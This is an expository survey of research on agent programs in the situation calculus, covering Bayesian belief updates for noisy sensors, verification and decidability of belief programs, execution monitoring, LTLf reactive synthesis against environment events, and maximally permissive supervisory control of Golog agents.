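The underlying theory comes from *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999). Each world the agent considers possible has a weight, and the agent's degree of belief in a statement is the share of the total weight on worlds where the statement is true. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) gives the example of a robot facing a wall that is a whole number of units away, from 2 to 11. If each of the ten distances has a weight of 0.1, the robot believes to degree 0.7 that the wall is less than 9 units away. The paper also extends the theory to continuous quantities by replacing sums with integrals.

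A sensor reading changes the weights by Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies its belief in each possibility by the probability of getting this reading if the possibility is true. It then divides the products by their sum, so that the new beliefs add up to 1:

`new belief in u = old belief in u × probability of the reading given u ÷ sum of all these products`

Suppose the robot's distance sensor gives the true distance half the time, one unit too little a quarter of the time and one unit too much a quarter of the time. After a reading of 5, multiplying the prior belief in each distance by the probability of that reading gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a distance of 5 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 each for 4 and 6. Dividing 0.05 by the total, 0.1, shows that the robot now believes to degree 0.5 that the distance is 5, up from 0.1. A second reading of 5 raises this to two thirds.

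The result depends on the beliefs the agent started with and on the error rates it assumes for its sensor. If either is wrong, the new beliefs can be badly wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The rule also treats the errors of successive readings as independent, given the state of the world. If a dirty lens causes the same error every time, ten identical readings are hardly better evidence than one. To get sensible beliefs in that case, the designer has to add the dirt to the theory as a fluent.

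A move with an unreliable motor gives the agent no result to learn from. To find its new belief in a position, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the ways it could have got there:

`new belief in u = sum over all u′ of (old belief in u′ × probability that the move leads from u′ to u)`

Moves therefore tend to spread an agent's beliefs over more possibilities, and sensing tends to concentrate them again.

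### A robot that trusts its sensor too much

*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) uses the example of a robot looking for coffee along a line of numbered positions. The coffee is at position 2. When the robot tries to move one unit east, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays where it is, and it doesn't notice which happened. Its coffee sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 at position 2, 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 everywhere else, but the robot's own theory describes the sensor as perfect.

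A simplified version of the robot's program is

`while B(h = 2) < 1 do (east; sense)`

where `h` is the robot's position and `B(h = 2)` is its degree of belief that it is at the coffee. The robot keeps moving and sensing until it is certain. At the start it believes that it is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows how its beliefs change if the first reading is positive, and what it would believe if it knew the sensor's true error rates.

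| Position | At the start | After one move | After a positive reading, trusting the sensor | After a positive reading, with the true error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The value for position 1 after the move is 1/2 because the robot may have started at 1 and stayed (1/4) or started at 0 and moved (1/4). A perfect sensor gives a positive reading only at position 2, so a single positive reading makes the robot certain it has found the coffee.

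Suppose the robot actually started at 0. After one move, it is at position 1 with probability 0.5, where the sensor gives a false positive with probability 0.1. So with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the robot becomes certain that it is at 2. This belief is always wrong, because one move cannot take the robot from 0 to 2.

The chance of error grows if the program keeps running. By calculation from the same numbers, a robot starting at 0 stops at the coffee with probability 8/11, or about 73%. With probability 24/121, or about 20%, it stops at position 1 or 3, certain that it is at 2. In the remaining 7% of runs, it passes the coffee without a positive reading and keeps going east forever, becoming more confident with each negative reading that it is at position 1.

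A robot that knew the true error rates could never be completely certain that it wasn't at position 1, because positions 1 and 2 can both produce either reading. The designer would have to lower this program's threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two positive readings in a row after the first move would be enough, because they raise the robot's belief to 0.97.

### Properties of beliefs and properties of the world

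To state what a belief program should do, Liu and Lakemeyer use a variant of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal operators. The formula

`P≤0.05[F≤2 B(h = 2: 1)]`

requires that the probability of the robot becoming certain within two steps that it is at 2 is at most 0.05. `F` stands for "eventually", and the attached `≤2` limits it to two steps. `B(h = 2: 1)` means that the robot believes to degree 1 that it is at 2. `G` stands for "always".

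The formula contains two probabilities. `B` comes from the agent's weights and can be wrong about the world, while `P` comes from the true behaviour of the motors and sensors and measures how often a certain kind of run occurs. Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, cite an earlier proof that neither can replace the other in general.

A proof about what the robot will believe therefore doesn't establish where it will be. If the robot starts at 0, the property `P≥0.9[F B(h = 2: 1)]` is true of the program above, because the robot becomes certain that it is at 2 in about 93% of runs. But in 20% of runs, it is at some point certain of being at 2 while it is somewhere else. A designer who verified only the first property would know that the robot will probably stop, but not whether there will be coffee where it stops. Ruling out this error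 requires a property that refers to the robot's actual position, and Liu and Lakemeyer's formulas can only refer to the agent's beliefs. They point out that the formulas could use statements about the world instead, but their theorems don't cover this.

An agent with a wrong theory of its sensor may also get a reading that it considers impossible. Suppose the robot is at position 1, is certain that it is at 2, and senses once more. The true probability of a negative reading is 0.9, but under the robot's theory, that reading has probability 0 at position 2. If the reading is negative, all the products in the updating rule are 0, so the rule divides by their sum, 0, and has no result.

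For this reason, the 2025 paper requires that the agent's theory of actions and sensors match the true one. The 2022 coffee robot does not meet this requirement, so the new version has a sensor that really is perfect. A move now covers one or two units with equal probability, and the robot starts certain that it is at 0, although according to the world description it could be at 0 or somewhere to the west.

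False certainty is still possible under the new requirement, because the robot may be wrong about where it started. If it starts at −1, its first move takes it to 0 or 1, but it believes that it is at 1 or 2. A negative reading then rules out 2, and the robot becomes certain that it is at 1, which is false half the time. It can also still get an "impossible" reading. If it starts at −1 and moves one unit three times, taking a reading after each move, it ends at 2 but believes that it is at 4 or 5. The positive reading it gets at 2 conflicts with both of those positions.

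### How a program becomes a decision process

To calculate the probabilities in these formulas, a verifier treats the program as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action in each state and fixed probabilities determine the next state. In a belief program, a state consists of everything that has happened so far, including outcomes the agent could not observe, and the part of the program left to execute. If the robot moves east, there is one possible next state for each distance it may cover, and if it senses, there is one for each reading.

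The robot doesn't know how far it has moved, so its choices cannot depend on that distance. A policy, which is a rule that selects an action in each state, is proper only if it selects the same action in all states where the agent's knowledge base is the same. The process is thus a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the agent's belief distribution serves as its observation.

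Policies matter when a program leaves choices open. In the 2025 version of the coffee program, the robot can choose in each round whether to move or to sense. Liu and Lakemeyer ask whether, with probability at least 0.5, the robot will become certain within two steps that it is at position 2. If it starts at position 0 and moves before sensing, the probability is exactly 0.5. But the program also allows it to move twice, sense twice, or sense before moving, and then the probability is 0. The program fails because the property has to hold for every proper policy. It also fails the weaker requirement that the robot eventually become certain, because the robot is allowed to stand still and sense forever. Their method does not address the separate problem of finding the best policy.

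The decision process is usually infinite because the record of past events keeps growing. Each possible world also has its own process. If the robot might start at 0 or further west, a verifier would have to examine one infinite process for a start at 0, another for a start at −1, and so on.

### Why no algorithm can verify every belief program

Verifying programs with unreliable sensors is undecidable in general, as it is for other programs that sense. Liu and Lakemeyer wanted to know whether simpler actions would help, so they removed the other known causes of undecidability. They limited arithmetic to addition and multiplication on real numbers, which is decidable, and excluded the construct that picks an argument. Verification remained undecidable, even for simple actions in a world with finitely many states.

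In bounded theories, by contrast, a finite graph covers everything the agent may come to know. Two doors give four possible worlds and at most 15 states of knowledge, but there are infinitely many ways to distribute probabilities over those worlds. For example, if an unobserved action closes an open door half the time, the agent's belief that the door is open halves each time the action is repeated, falling from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without ever returning to an earlier value.

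The proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and reads a word letter by letter. Each letter moves it from its current state to a new one with fixed probabilities. The emptiness problem is to decide whether some word leaves the automaton in an accepting state with at least a given probability `ξ`. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can solve this problem for all automata.

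Liu and Lakemeyer turn any probabilistic automaton into a belief program in four steps:

1. A single fluent records the automaton's current state, and the agent knows the initial state.
2. Each letter becomes an action that changes the fluent with the same probabilities as the letter. The agent doesn't observe the new state.
3. The program repeatedly chooses any of these actions as long as the agent's belief that the state is accepting is below `ξ`.
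4. The property to verify is that this belief always stays below `ξ`, written `P=1[G B(accepting) < ξ]`.

After any series of actions, the agent's belief in each state equals the probability that the automaton is in that state after reading the corresponding word. The property is therefore true if and only if no word's acceptance probability reaches the threshold. An algorithm that could verify every such program would also solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable. The program in this proof never uses a sensor, so verification is undecidable even when unobserved effects of actions are the only source of uncertainty.

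In this construction, the probabilities of an action's outcomes depend on the current state. The problem remains undecidable even if these probabilities are fixed, as long as the action's effects may still depend on the state. The second proof uses automata with a single random transition, which works like a coin toss, because the emptiness problem is undecidable even for these. The corresponding action always tosses the same coin, but the result changes the fluent only if the automaton is in the right state.

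Liu and Lakemeyer summarise the results by how much probabilities and effects may depend on the state. A "local" effect here sets a fluent to a value named in the action, possibly under a condition. For example, an action might set a lift to a given level if the power is on.

| Probabilities of outcomes | Effects of actions | Is verification decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| May depend on the state | Independent of the state | No |
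| Independent of the state | Local, may depend on the state | No |
| Independent of the state | Independent of the state | Unknown |

Settling the unknown case would not help an agent with sensors, because a reading is useful only if its probability depends on the state. The coffee robot doesn't fit any of the three rows, because its new position is its old position plus the distance covered. Its beliefs may spread over more and more positions as it moves.

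Local effects were one of the restrictions that made verification decidable for Golog programs without sensing, but they are not enough to make it decidable when the agent has degrees of belief.

### Properties with a limited number of steps

Verification becomes decidable if the designer restricts the property instead of the actions. Liu and Lakemeyer call a formula bounded if every "until" or "eventually" in it has a maximum number of steps and no `P` appears inside another `P`. "With probability at least 0.5, the robot is certain within two steps" is bounded, while "the robot is eventually certain" is not. They prove that an algorithm can verify every bounded formula for any theory that meets their general conditions, which include that the agent's theory match the world's. Each action and sensor must also have only finitely many possible outcomes, and the agent must start with a single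 belief distribution over finitely many possibilities.

If the limit is `k` steps, the algorithm needs to consider only sequences of up to `k` actions. There may still be infinitely many possible worlds, so it sorts them into classes, as Zarrieß and Claßen did for programs without sensing, but compares them only over these sequences. It compares them using statements that include the program's tests, the conditions that determine the probabilities of outcomes, and the beliefs mentioned in the property.

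The 2022 example with two steps has three classes: the robot starts at 0, at −1, or further west. If it starts at −1, it can reach position 1 in two moves, where the sensor may give a false positive, but it cannot get that far if it starts further west. For each class, the algorithm builds a finite POMDP and passes it to an existing probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm. The program meets the requirement if all of these POMDPs do.

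The answer can depend on whether the probability limit is an upper or a lower one. The robot in the 2022 paper becomes certain within two steps with probability 0.05 if it starts at 0, and with probability 0 if it starts anywhere further west. The program therefore satisfies "at most 0.05" but not "at least 0.05", since one class of worlds is enough to violate a limit. The upper limit is more useful to a designer who wants to limit false certainty.

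A step limit suits a robot with a short task, but the number of sequences to check grows quickly with the limit. The coffee robot has two possible outcomes for a move and two possible readings, which gives 4ᵏ sequences of `k` events, or more than a million for ten steps.

### Symbolic dynamic programming

*Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang et al., 2023) presents an algorithm for a question that sets no limit on the number of steps. The designer specifies a belief the agent may reach, such as certainty that it is at the coffee, and a maximum probability `τ` of reaching it. The algorithm looks for a possible world and a policy that lead to this belief with probability above `τ`.

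The algorithm works backwards from the goal. With no steps left, the probability of reaching the goal is 1 if the agent already has the required belief and 0 otherwise. With one step left, the algorithm determines for each action which conditions must hold beforehand for the goal to hold afterwards, and weights them by the probabilities of the outcomes. It uses the results to calculate the values for two steps, and so on. This is dynamic programming with logical formulas in place of individual states. An entry such as "if `h = 0`, the probability is 0.2" covers every world in which the robot starts at 0, so the algorithm can handle infinitely many worlds at once.

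In Liu and colleagues' example, the robot's sensor is perfect, and a move covers one unit with probability 0.8 or two units with probability 0.2. The robot believes it starts at 0, but it actually starts there or further west. The designer wants the probability that the robot ever becomes certain it is at 2 to be at most 0.1.

- With no steps, the probability is 0, because the robot is certain that it is at 0.
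- With one step, it is still 0. After a move, the robot believes to degree 0.8 that it is at 1 and to degree 0.2 that it is at 2. If it senses without moving, it can only get a negative reading.
- With two steps, the robot can move and then sense. If it starts at 0, it gets to position 2 with probability 0.2, and the positive reading makes it certain.

Since 0.2 is more than 0.1, the algorithm stops and reports a violation. If it finds no violation within the user's step limit, it returns "unknown".

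The algorithm can therefore refute a property of this kind but never prove it. Suppose the robot is known to start at exactly 0. It can become certain of being at 2 either after its first move, with probability 0.2, or by moving to 1 and then to 2, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Together these give 0.84, the highest probability it can achieve, because otherwise it jumps over position 2 and cannot turn back. A limit of 0.9 is thus safe, but the algorithm would return "unknown" however many steps it examined, because it never calculates what might happen after the last one. If a limit is not safe, the algorithm will find the violation, given enough steps, time and memory.

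Liu and colleagues tested a prototype only on the coffee robot, using a laptop-class processor and 8 GB of memory. They compared a basic version with one that simplifies formulas and merges equivalent ones. For four steps, the simplifying version needed 132 tables of formulas and values, compared with 1,806 for the basic version, but it took about 5.5 minutes instead of half a second. These figures follow the paper's text, because the column labels in its results table appear to be swapped. Both versions ran out of memory at five steps.

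## How are events that the agent did not cause taken into account?

The coffee robot's motor and sensor fail with known probabilities, which a verifier can use in its calculations. The probabilities of other people's actions are rarely known. Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to an office when someone closes a door in front of it. A designer can treat the closing as a report that adds to the robot's knowledge, as a disturbance that the robot has to recover from, or as an opponent's move that the robot should have been prepared for. The guarantees that are possible depend on this choice.

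### Events as reports

An agent can learn from any exogenous event in the same way as from the sensor reports of Banihashemi and colleagues. In the travel example, suppose that another customer can buy the last seat:

`Poss(sellout, s) ≡ Seats(s)`

`Seats(do(a, s)) ≡ Seats(s) ∧ a ≠ sellout`

If `sellout` occurs before the agent has asked the airline, the agent learns that a seat was available until then, because the event would otherwise have been impossible. It also learns from the second axiom that none is available now. A later query can therefore only return "no".

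The rule for online steps still requires the agent to know that its own action is possible, but it only requires events of any kind to be consistent with what the agent knows. Formally, let `KB` be the agent's knowledge base, `s` the current situation, `δ` the remaining program, and `δ′` the program left after the next step.

- The agent may perform its own action `a` if `KB ⊨ Trans(δ, s, δ′, do(a, s))`.
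- An event `e` may occur if `KB` is consistent with `Trans(δ, s, δ′, do(e, s))`.

The two conditions differ because an agent can choose not to take an action it is unsure about, but it doesn't control events. If the rule required the agent to know that an event is possible, neither answer from the airline would be a legal next step for an agent that doesn't know whether there is a seat, and every run would end at the query.

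Under the weaker condition for events, an agent may not know what remains of its program after an event. An example is the program `[Seats?; call; book] | [¬Seats?; call; train]`, where `call` is an incoming phone call. If the agent doesn't know whether there is a seat when the phone rings, the call is consistent with both branches, so the agent cannot tell whether `book` or `train` comes next. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore consider only agents that always know what remains of their program after an event. The program `call; ([Seats?; book] | [¬Seats?; train])` avoids the problem because the same program remains after the call in every model.

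As with sensing, the rule keeps the agent from attempting impossible actions if the axioms are correct and the agent registers every event, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish. If the flight and the trains can all sell out, the rule allows these events, and the agent then has no action to take. Banihashemi and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, because they are mainly interested in sensor reports and requests from outside. They leave events caused by an adversary to future work.

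### Events as disturbances

A programmer could try to write a response to every possible event into the program. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, thought that this would be too difficult. They preferred to let the programmer write a simple program and have a separate execution monitor, written by someone more experienced, keep the robot on track. Their system repeats the following cycle:

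1. The interpreter performs one step of the program. A "brave" interpreter does so without looking ahead, while a "cautious" one first checks that the rest of the program can be completed if nothing interferes.
2. The monitor checks whether an exogenous event has made the actual situation differ from the expected one.
3. If the rest of the program can still be completed from the actual situation, the monitor leaves the program unchanged.
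4. Otherwise, the monitor searches for the shortest sequence of actions after which the rest can be completed, and inserts this sequence before it.

The program always ends with a test of whether its goal has been achieved. An altered program might do things that the programmer didn't intend, but it cannot finish without passing this test.

The monitor needs a record of which events have occurred, but robots usually observe only the effects of events. A robot may see that a sandwich is gone without seeing the dog eat it. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest comparing each fluent's observed and predicted values and adding a fictitious action to the history for every difference. In a published workshop discussion of the paper, they agreed that it was also unrealistic to assume that observations are correct.

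In one example, a robot builds a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" or "paris" from top to bottom. All the blocks start on the table, and none of them has a "p". The cautious interpreter finds that "paris" cannot be completed and starts building "rome". A brave interpreter might have started on "paris" and got stuck.

The robot chooses an "e" as the base, and then a stranger starts moving blocks. The stranger piles two blocks on one "m" and puts an "i" on one of the three "o" blocks. Another "m" and two "o" blocks are still free, so the monitor does nothing. Next, the stranger covers the remaining "o" blocks, one with an "i" and the other with an "r". The program can no longer finish, so the monitor inserts one action to put the "r" on the table. The robot does so, places the "m" on the "e" and chooses the freed "o" as its next block. The stranger then piles an "a" and two "r" blocks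 on this "o", and the monitor inserts three actions to remove them.

Those three actions are the shortest repair for the remaining program, in which the choice of "o" block is already fixed. If the monitor could change that choice, one action would be enough, because the robot could take the "i" off one of the other "o" blocks.

The monitor also fails to recognise helpful events. Suppose the robot has placed the "m" on the "e", and the stranger finishes the tower correctly. The remaining program still contains the instruction to put an "o" on the "m", which is impossible because one is already there. The monitor would therefore have the robot take the "r" and the "o" off the tower and put them back. At the workshop, a participant asked whether the robot would knock down a finished tower to build it itself, and was told that avoiding this was a research issue.

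De Giacomo and colleagues define several correctness properties for monitors but do not prove them. The weakest requires that every new program the monitor produces has an execution ending in a desirable situation. Their monitor has this property because it accepts only programs that can be completed, and completion includes the goal test. But a monitor that never produced a program would also have it. A stronger version requires the monitor to always find a new program under conditions the designer specifies. In the blocks world this is possible as long as other people only move blocks, since the robot can take everything apart and restore the arrangement it expected. If someone removes every block with an "r", no sequence of actions helps, so the search continues until it reaches a preset limit and the robot stops with a half-built tower.

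Repeated events are a separate problem because the monitor plans each repair as if nothing else will happen. A stranger who covers the "o" again each time the robot clears it can prevent the robot from ever finishing the tower, even though every repair is correct. The robot is therefore guaranteed to finish only if the disturbances stop and a repair exists. This guarantee also relies on the tower program having no loops, because a cautious interpreter could repeat an optional loop forever while still being able to finish at every step.

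### Events as moves of an opponent

An agent that plans for events before they occur needs a policy that works whatever other people do. Computing such a policy from a specification is called reactive synthesis. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2025) presents a synthesis method for Golog programs. The user supplies the program, an action theory and a goal in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. On a finite run, "eventually always `φ`" means that `φ` is true at the end.

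Hofmann and Claßen divide actions into the agent's and the environment's, where the environment stands for everything outside the agent's control. The environment may act any number of times before the agent gets a turn. In each situation, the policy selects a set of actions, one of which happens next. It can exclude the agent's actions but must include every possible environment action, much as a supervisor cannot forbid uncontrollable actions. The resulting runs must satisfy the goal in every world that fits the theory. The policy must also keep reaching points where the program may end and the agent plans to do nothing more. Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops at such a point.

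The algorithm builds a finite game arena, under the same restrictions on formulas, effects and actions that make Golog programs without sensing verifiable. Each state of the arena records the class of worlds the agent is in, the effects of the actions so far, the remaining program and what the goal still requires. To keep track of the goal, the algorithm splits temporal formulas into a part about the present and a part about the future. For example, "eventually the room is clean" becomes "the room is clean now, or it will eventually be clean from the next step on".

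The algorithm then works backwards from the states in which the program may end and the goal is satisfied. It adds a state to the winning set in either of two cases:

- The environment can act in this state, and all its possible actions lead to winning states.
- The environment cannot act, and at least one of the agent's actions leads to a winning state.

The environment might still spoil the result after the program has reached a satisfactory end. The algorithm therefore tries different sets of end states until it finds one in which the agent can always get back to a satisfactory end.

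### A delivery game

Suppose the robot with the parcel starts in a lobby. It can reach the office through a small vestibule or a longer corridor. The outer door of the vestibule locks behind the robot, and someone may permanently close the inner door while the robot is inside.

| State | What the robot can do | What the environment can do | Winning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Enter the vestibule or the corridor | Nothing | Yes |
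| Vestibule, inner door open | Deliver the parcel | Close the door | No |
| Vestibule, inner door closed | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Corridor | Deliver the parcel | Nothing | Yes |
| Parcel delivered | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The algorithm starts with the state "parcel delivered". In the first round it adds the corridor, where the environment cannot act and the robot can deliver the parcel. It doesn't add the vestibule with the open door, because the environment can close the door and trap the robot. In the second round it adds the lobby, from which the robot can enter the corridor. No other state qualifies, so the winning policy is to take the corridor.

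A robot with an execution monitor might lose this game. Its cautious interpreter would accept the route through the vestibule because that route leads to the office if nothing interferes. If someone then closed the inner door, the monitor would find no sequence of actions that gets the robot out.

### How large a game can the method solve?

Hofmann and Claßen tested their method on two tasks that include events the robot does not control. In the first, a robot collects dirty dishes from several rooms while people keep leaving more, although each dish can be used only once. No dirty dishes may be left in the rooms at the end. In the second, a robot moves boxes between shelves, and the environment determines whether it drops one. When a box is dropped, every fragile object inside breaks unless the box contains bubble wrap. The contents of one particular box must end up intact on the second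 shelf.

| Task | States in the arena | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 seconds |
| 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 69 seconds |
| 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 31 minutes |
| 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 2.6 minutes |
| 2 rooms, 2 dishes | – | No result in 2 hours |
| 1 box | 162 | 11.8 seconds |
| 2 boxes | 7,584 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 3 boxes | – | No result in 4 hours |

The boxes may contain any number of objects, and the theory doesn't specify which of them are fragile. The 162 states for one box therefore cover infinitely many possible worlds, which a method that needs a complete list of objects couldn't do. But two boxes already take hours, partly because the algorithm considers every order in which the robot could handle them, even though the order makes no difference. Hofmann had earlier reported that the general method for synthesis with timing constraints, such as switching on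 a camera early enough for it to be ready, also did not scale well. He developed a faster method that relies on simplifying assumptions.

### What the agent can see

In Hofmann and Claßen's definition, a policy may depend on the actual world, including facts that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two identical corridors, one of which is a dead end with no way back. Each possible world has a winning policy, which is to take the corridor that is free in that world, so the definition is satisfied. But a robot that cannot see which corridor is free has no single policy that works in both worlds. The same gap between a plan existing and the agent being able to carry it out led to the requirement of epistemic feasibility.

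*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) addresses this gap for systems described by a fixed list of true-or-false variables. Building on earlier work by De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi, it uses a game whose states are belief states, each containing all the possibilities that fit the agent's observations. A strategy wins only if it works for every possibility in the belief state. In the example with two corridors, the lobby's belief state contains both worlds, and neither direction is safe in both, so the algorithm would correctly report that no winning strategy exists. The drawback is that the number of belief states can grow exponentially with the number of ordinary states.

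### When no policy wins

The main objection to treating events as an opponent's moves is that often no policy succeeds in the worst case. Without the corridor, "parcel delivered" is the only winning state in the delivery game, because someone can always close the inner door before the robot gets through. Most people in an office building don't deliberately block robots, so a method that reports only "no policy" is of little use to the designer.

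One reply is to add assumptions about the environment. Suppose people may close the inner door once, but will then reopen it and leave it open. The state in which the robot is in the vestibule and the door will stay open is winning, because the environment can no longer act and the robot can deliver the parcel. The state in which the door is closed is also winning, because the only possible next event is that someone reopens it. The original vestibule state is winning too, because the environment's only move there is to close the door. The robot can therefore enter the vestibule from the lobby and win without using the corridor.

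If people may open and close the door any number of times, this calculation no longer works. Each state, door open and door closed, would be winning only if the other were, so the algorithm never adds either. A fairness assumption can help, for example that a robot that keeps trying will eventually get through before the door closes. This rules out the only runs in which the robot fails, those where the door closes in time on every attempt. However, no finite observation can show that the assumption is false, because the next attempt might succeed. A limit of one closing is a stronger assumption but easier to check, because it is a safety property and a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the door closes a second time.

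*First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example in which, at each step, the environment sets a number `x` and the agent then chooses a number `y`. If `x` is never negative and rises by at most 2 per step, the agent can achieve its goal by choosing a `y` greater than `x + 2` at the start. Formally, the agent has to satisfy "if the assumption about `x` holds, so does the goal". An agent can sometimes satisfy such a formula by making the assumption false, but here the assumption is only about `x`, which the agent cannot change.

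*Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) also lets the designer write assumptions about the environment as a Golog program. In the delivery game, for instance, this program could be "either do nothing, or close the door and reopen it". The paper's procedure combines a graph of the agent's program with a model of the domain. Any strategy it finds is correct, but it may miss one that exists, because the general problem is undecidable. *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), published later that year, covers worlds described by a fixed, finite list of facts. The game is then finite, so a procedure can find a strategy whenever one exists, but unlike Hofmann and Claßen's method, this approach does not allow an unlimited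 number of objects.

If a designer has no good reason to trust any such assumption, the agent can still use a best-effort strategy, which is one where no other strategy achieves the goal against a strictly larger set of environment behaviours. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) uses these strategies and traces them to 2021 work by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin. In the game without the corridor, staying in the lobby never succeeds, while entering the vestibule and delivering the parcel succeeds whenever nobody closes the door in time. Entering is therefore the better strategy, although it does not guarantee delivery. With the corridor available, only strategies that are certain to deliver the parcel are best-effort, so the robot would not risk the vestibule.

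*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) considers agents with several objectives that they cannot guarantee all together. Its strategies use what the agent has observed the environment do, so they don't have to assume worst-case behavior throughout the run. For example, a robot with two parcels may at first be able to guarantee delivery of only the one that goes by the corridor. If, after delivering that parcel, it finds the inner door propped open, it can guarantee delivery of the second as well. In experiments with a prototype, the approach scaled well and added little computing time.

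## How can a supervisor restrict an agent whose knowledge is growing?

Reactive synthesis computes what an agent should do. Often, however, the agent already exists, and someone else wants it to follow additional rules. For example, a company might let its travel agents book anything except first-class seats. A supervisor enforces such rules by forbidding some of the agent's actions, and the agent chooses freely among the rest. The supervisor should forbid as little as possible, because unnecessary prohibitions remove options the agent may need later.

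### The least restrictive supervisor

The theory comes from control engineering. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, from the 1980s, studies systems that change through separate events, like machines that start, stop and break down. It describes a process by its language, meaning the set of event sequences the process can produce, and the rules by a second language, the set of legal sequences. A supervisor has to keep the process within the legal language by forbidding events. This is harder when some events are uncontrollable, meaning that the supervisor cannot forbid them. For example, an operator can refuse to start a machine but cannot forbid it to break down.

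A supervisor must look ahead and forbid harmless actions that could lead to harm it cannot prevent. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) illustrates this with a babysitter who cannot stop a child from getting muddy once the child is in the garden after rain. If the child must not get muddy, the babysitter has to keep the child indoors, even though going outside breaks no rule.

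A set of runs is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow the beginning of a run in the set, the extended sequence is also the beginning of a run in the set. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable subset of the legal runs.

Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to compute this sublanguage by repeated deletion. Suppose the child can play at home or visit a neighbour. During a visit, the neighbour decides whether they play cards or go into the garden, where the child may or may not get muddy. The babysitter controls only whether the visit takes place. The three legal runs are playing at home, visiting and playing cards, and visiting and coming back clean from the garden.

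1. In the first round, the algorithm deletes the run in which the child comes back clean, because mud could have followed at the same point.
2. In the second round, it deletes the visit with cards, because the neighbour could have chosen the garden, and no run in the garden is left.
3. In the third round, nothing changes, so the algorithm stops. Only playing at home remains.

If finite automata can recognise both languages, the procedure always stops after finitely many rounds.

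Merging controllable sets of runs produces another controllable set, because every beginning of a run in the merged set comes from one of the original sets, and an uncontrollable event cannot lead out of that set. Merging all the controllable sets of legal runs therefore gives the single largest one. A supervisor that allows exactly the runs in this set is called maximally permissive.

### Supervising a Golog program

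De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise applied this theory to ConGolog, using one program to specify what the agent may do and another to specify what the supervisor should allow. They consider only situation-determined programs, in which the actions performed so far determine what remains of the program. The program `a; (b | c)` is situation-determined because `b | c` always remains after `a`. The program `(a; b) | (a; c)` allows the same sequences but is not situation-determined, because either `b` or `c` could remain after `a`.

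If every action is controllable, the supervisor can run both programs in step and allow an action only if both programs do. Otherwise, the modeller adds a fluent `Au(a, s)`, which is true when action `a` is uncontrollable in situation `s`. This lets an action be controllable in some situations and uncontrollable in others. For example, a remote lock may stop people from opening a door only while the power is on.

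In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly picks an object from an unlimited supply, uses it any number of times and discards it. If an object breaks during use, the agent has to repair it. The specification allows each object to break at most once. The supervisor cannot forbid breaking, so it has to make the agent discard each object immediately after its first repair, because any further use might break it again. If the supervisor could forbid breaking, it would let the agent keep using a repaired object and forbid only the second break.

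De Giacomo and colleagues also consider relaxing the specification so that it no longer restricts uncontrollable actions. In this example, a relaxed supervisor would be useless because it would not restrict the agent at all.

A unique maximally permissive supervisor provably always exists, even with infinitely many objects. However, it may allow no runs at all. Suppose an agent's only program is `A2; (A3 | U1)`, where the specification forbids `U1` but the supervisor cannot prevent it. The supervisor then has to forbid `A2`, so the agent can do nothing.

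### An agent that does not know which case it is in

The 2012 theory is offline, so all reasoning uses the same knowledge base. Banihashemi and colleagues show why this does not work for an agent that learns. In their example, the agent does not know whether `P` holds, and its program is

`[P?; ((A; (C | U)) | (B; D))] | [¬P?; ((A; D) | (B; (C | U)))]`

The specification forbids `U`, which is uncontrollable. For example, `A` and `B` could be two corridors, with a baby asleep beside one of them. `P` means the baby is beside corridor `A`, `U` is the baby waking up, and `C` is getting past without waking it.

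| | After `A` | After `B` | Safe course |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P` is true | `C` or `U` | `D` | `B`, then `D` |
| `P` is false | `D` | `C` or `U` | `A`, then `D` |

The offline method produces a different supervisor for each case. If `P` is true, the supervisor allows only `B` followed by `D`, and if `P` is false, only `A` followed by `D`. Both supervisors are correct, but an agent that does not know whether `P` holds cannot tell which one to obey. A single supervisor for both cases has to forbid both `A` and `B`, so the agent cannot start.

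Now suppose the program begins by querying `P` and waiting for the report. There is now one supervisor that covers both cases, and it allows two complete runs:

- query, report that `P` is true, `B`, `D`
- query, report that `P` is false, `A`, `D`

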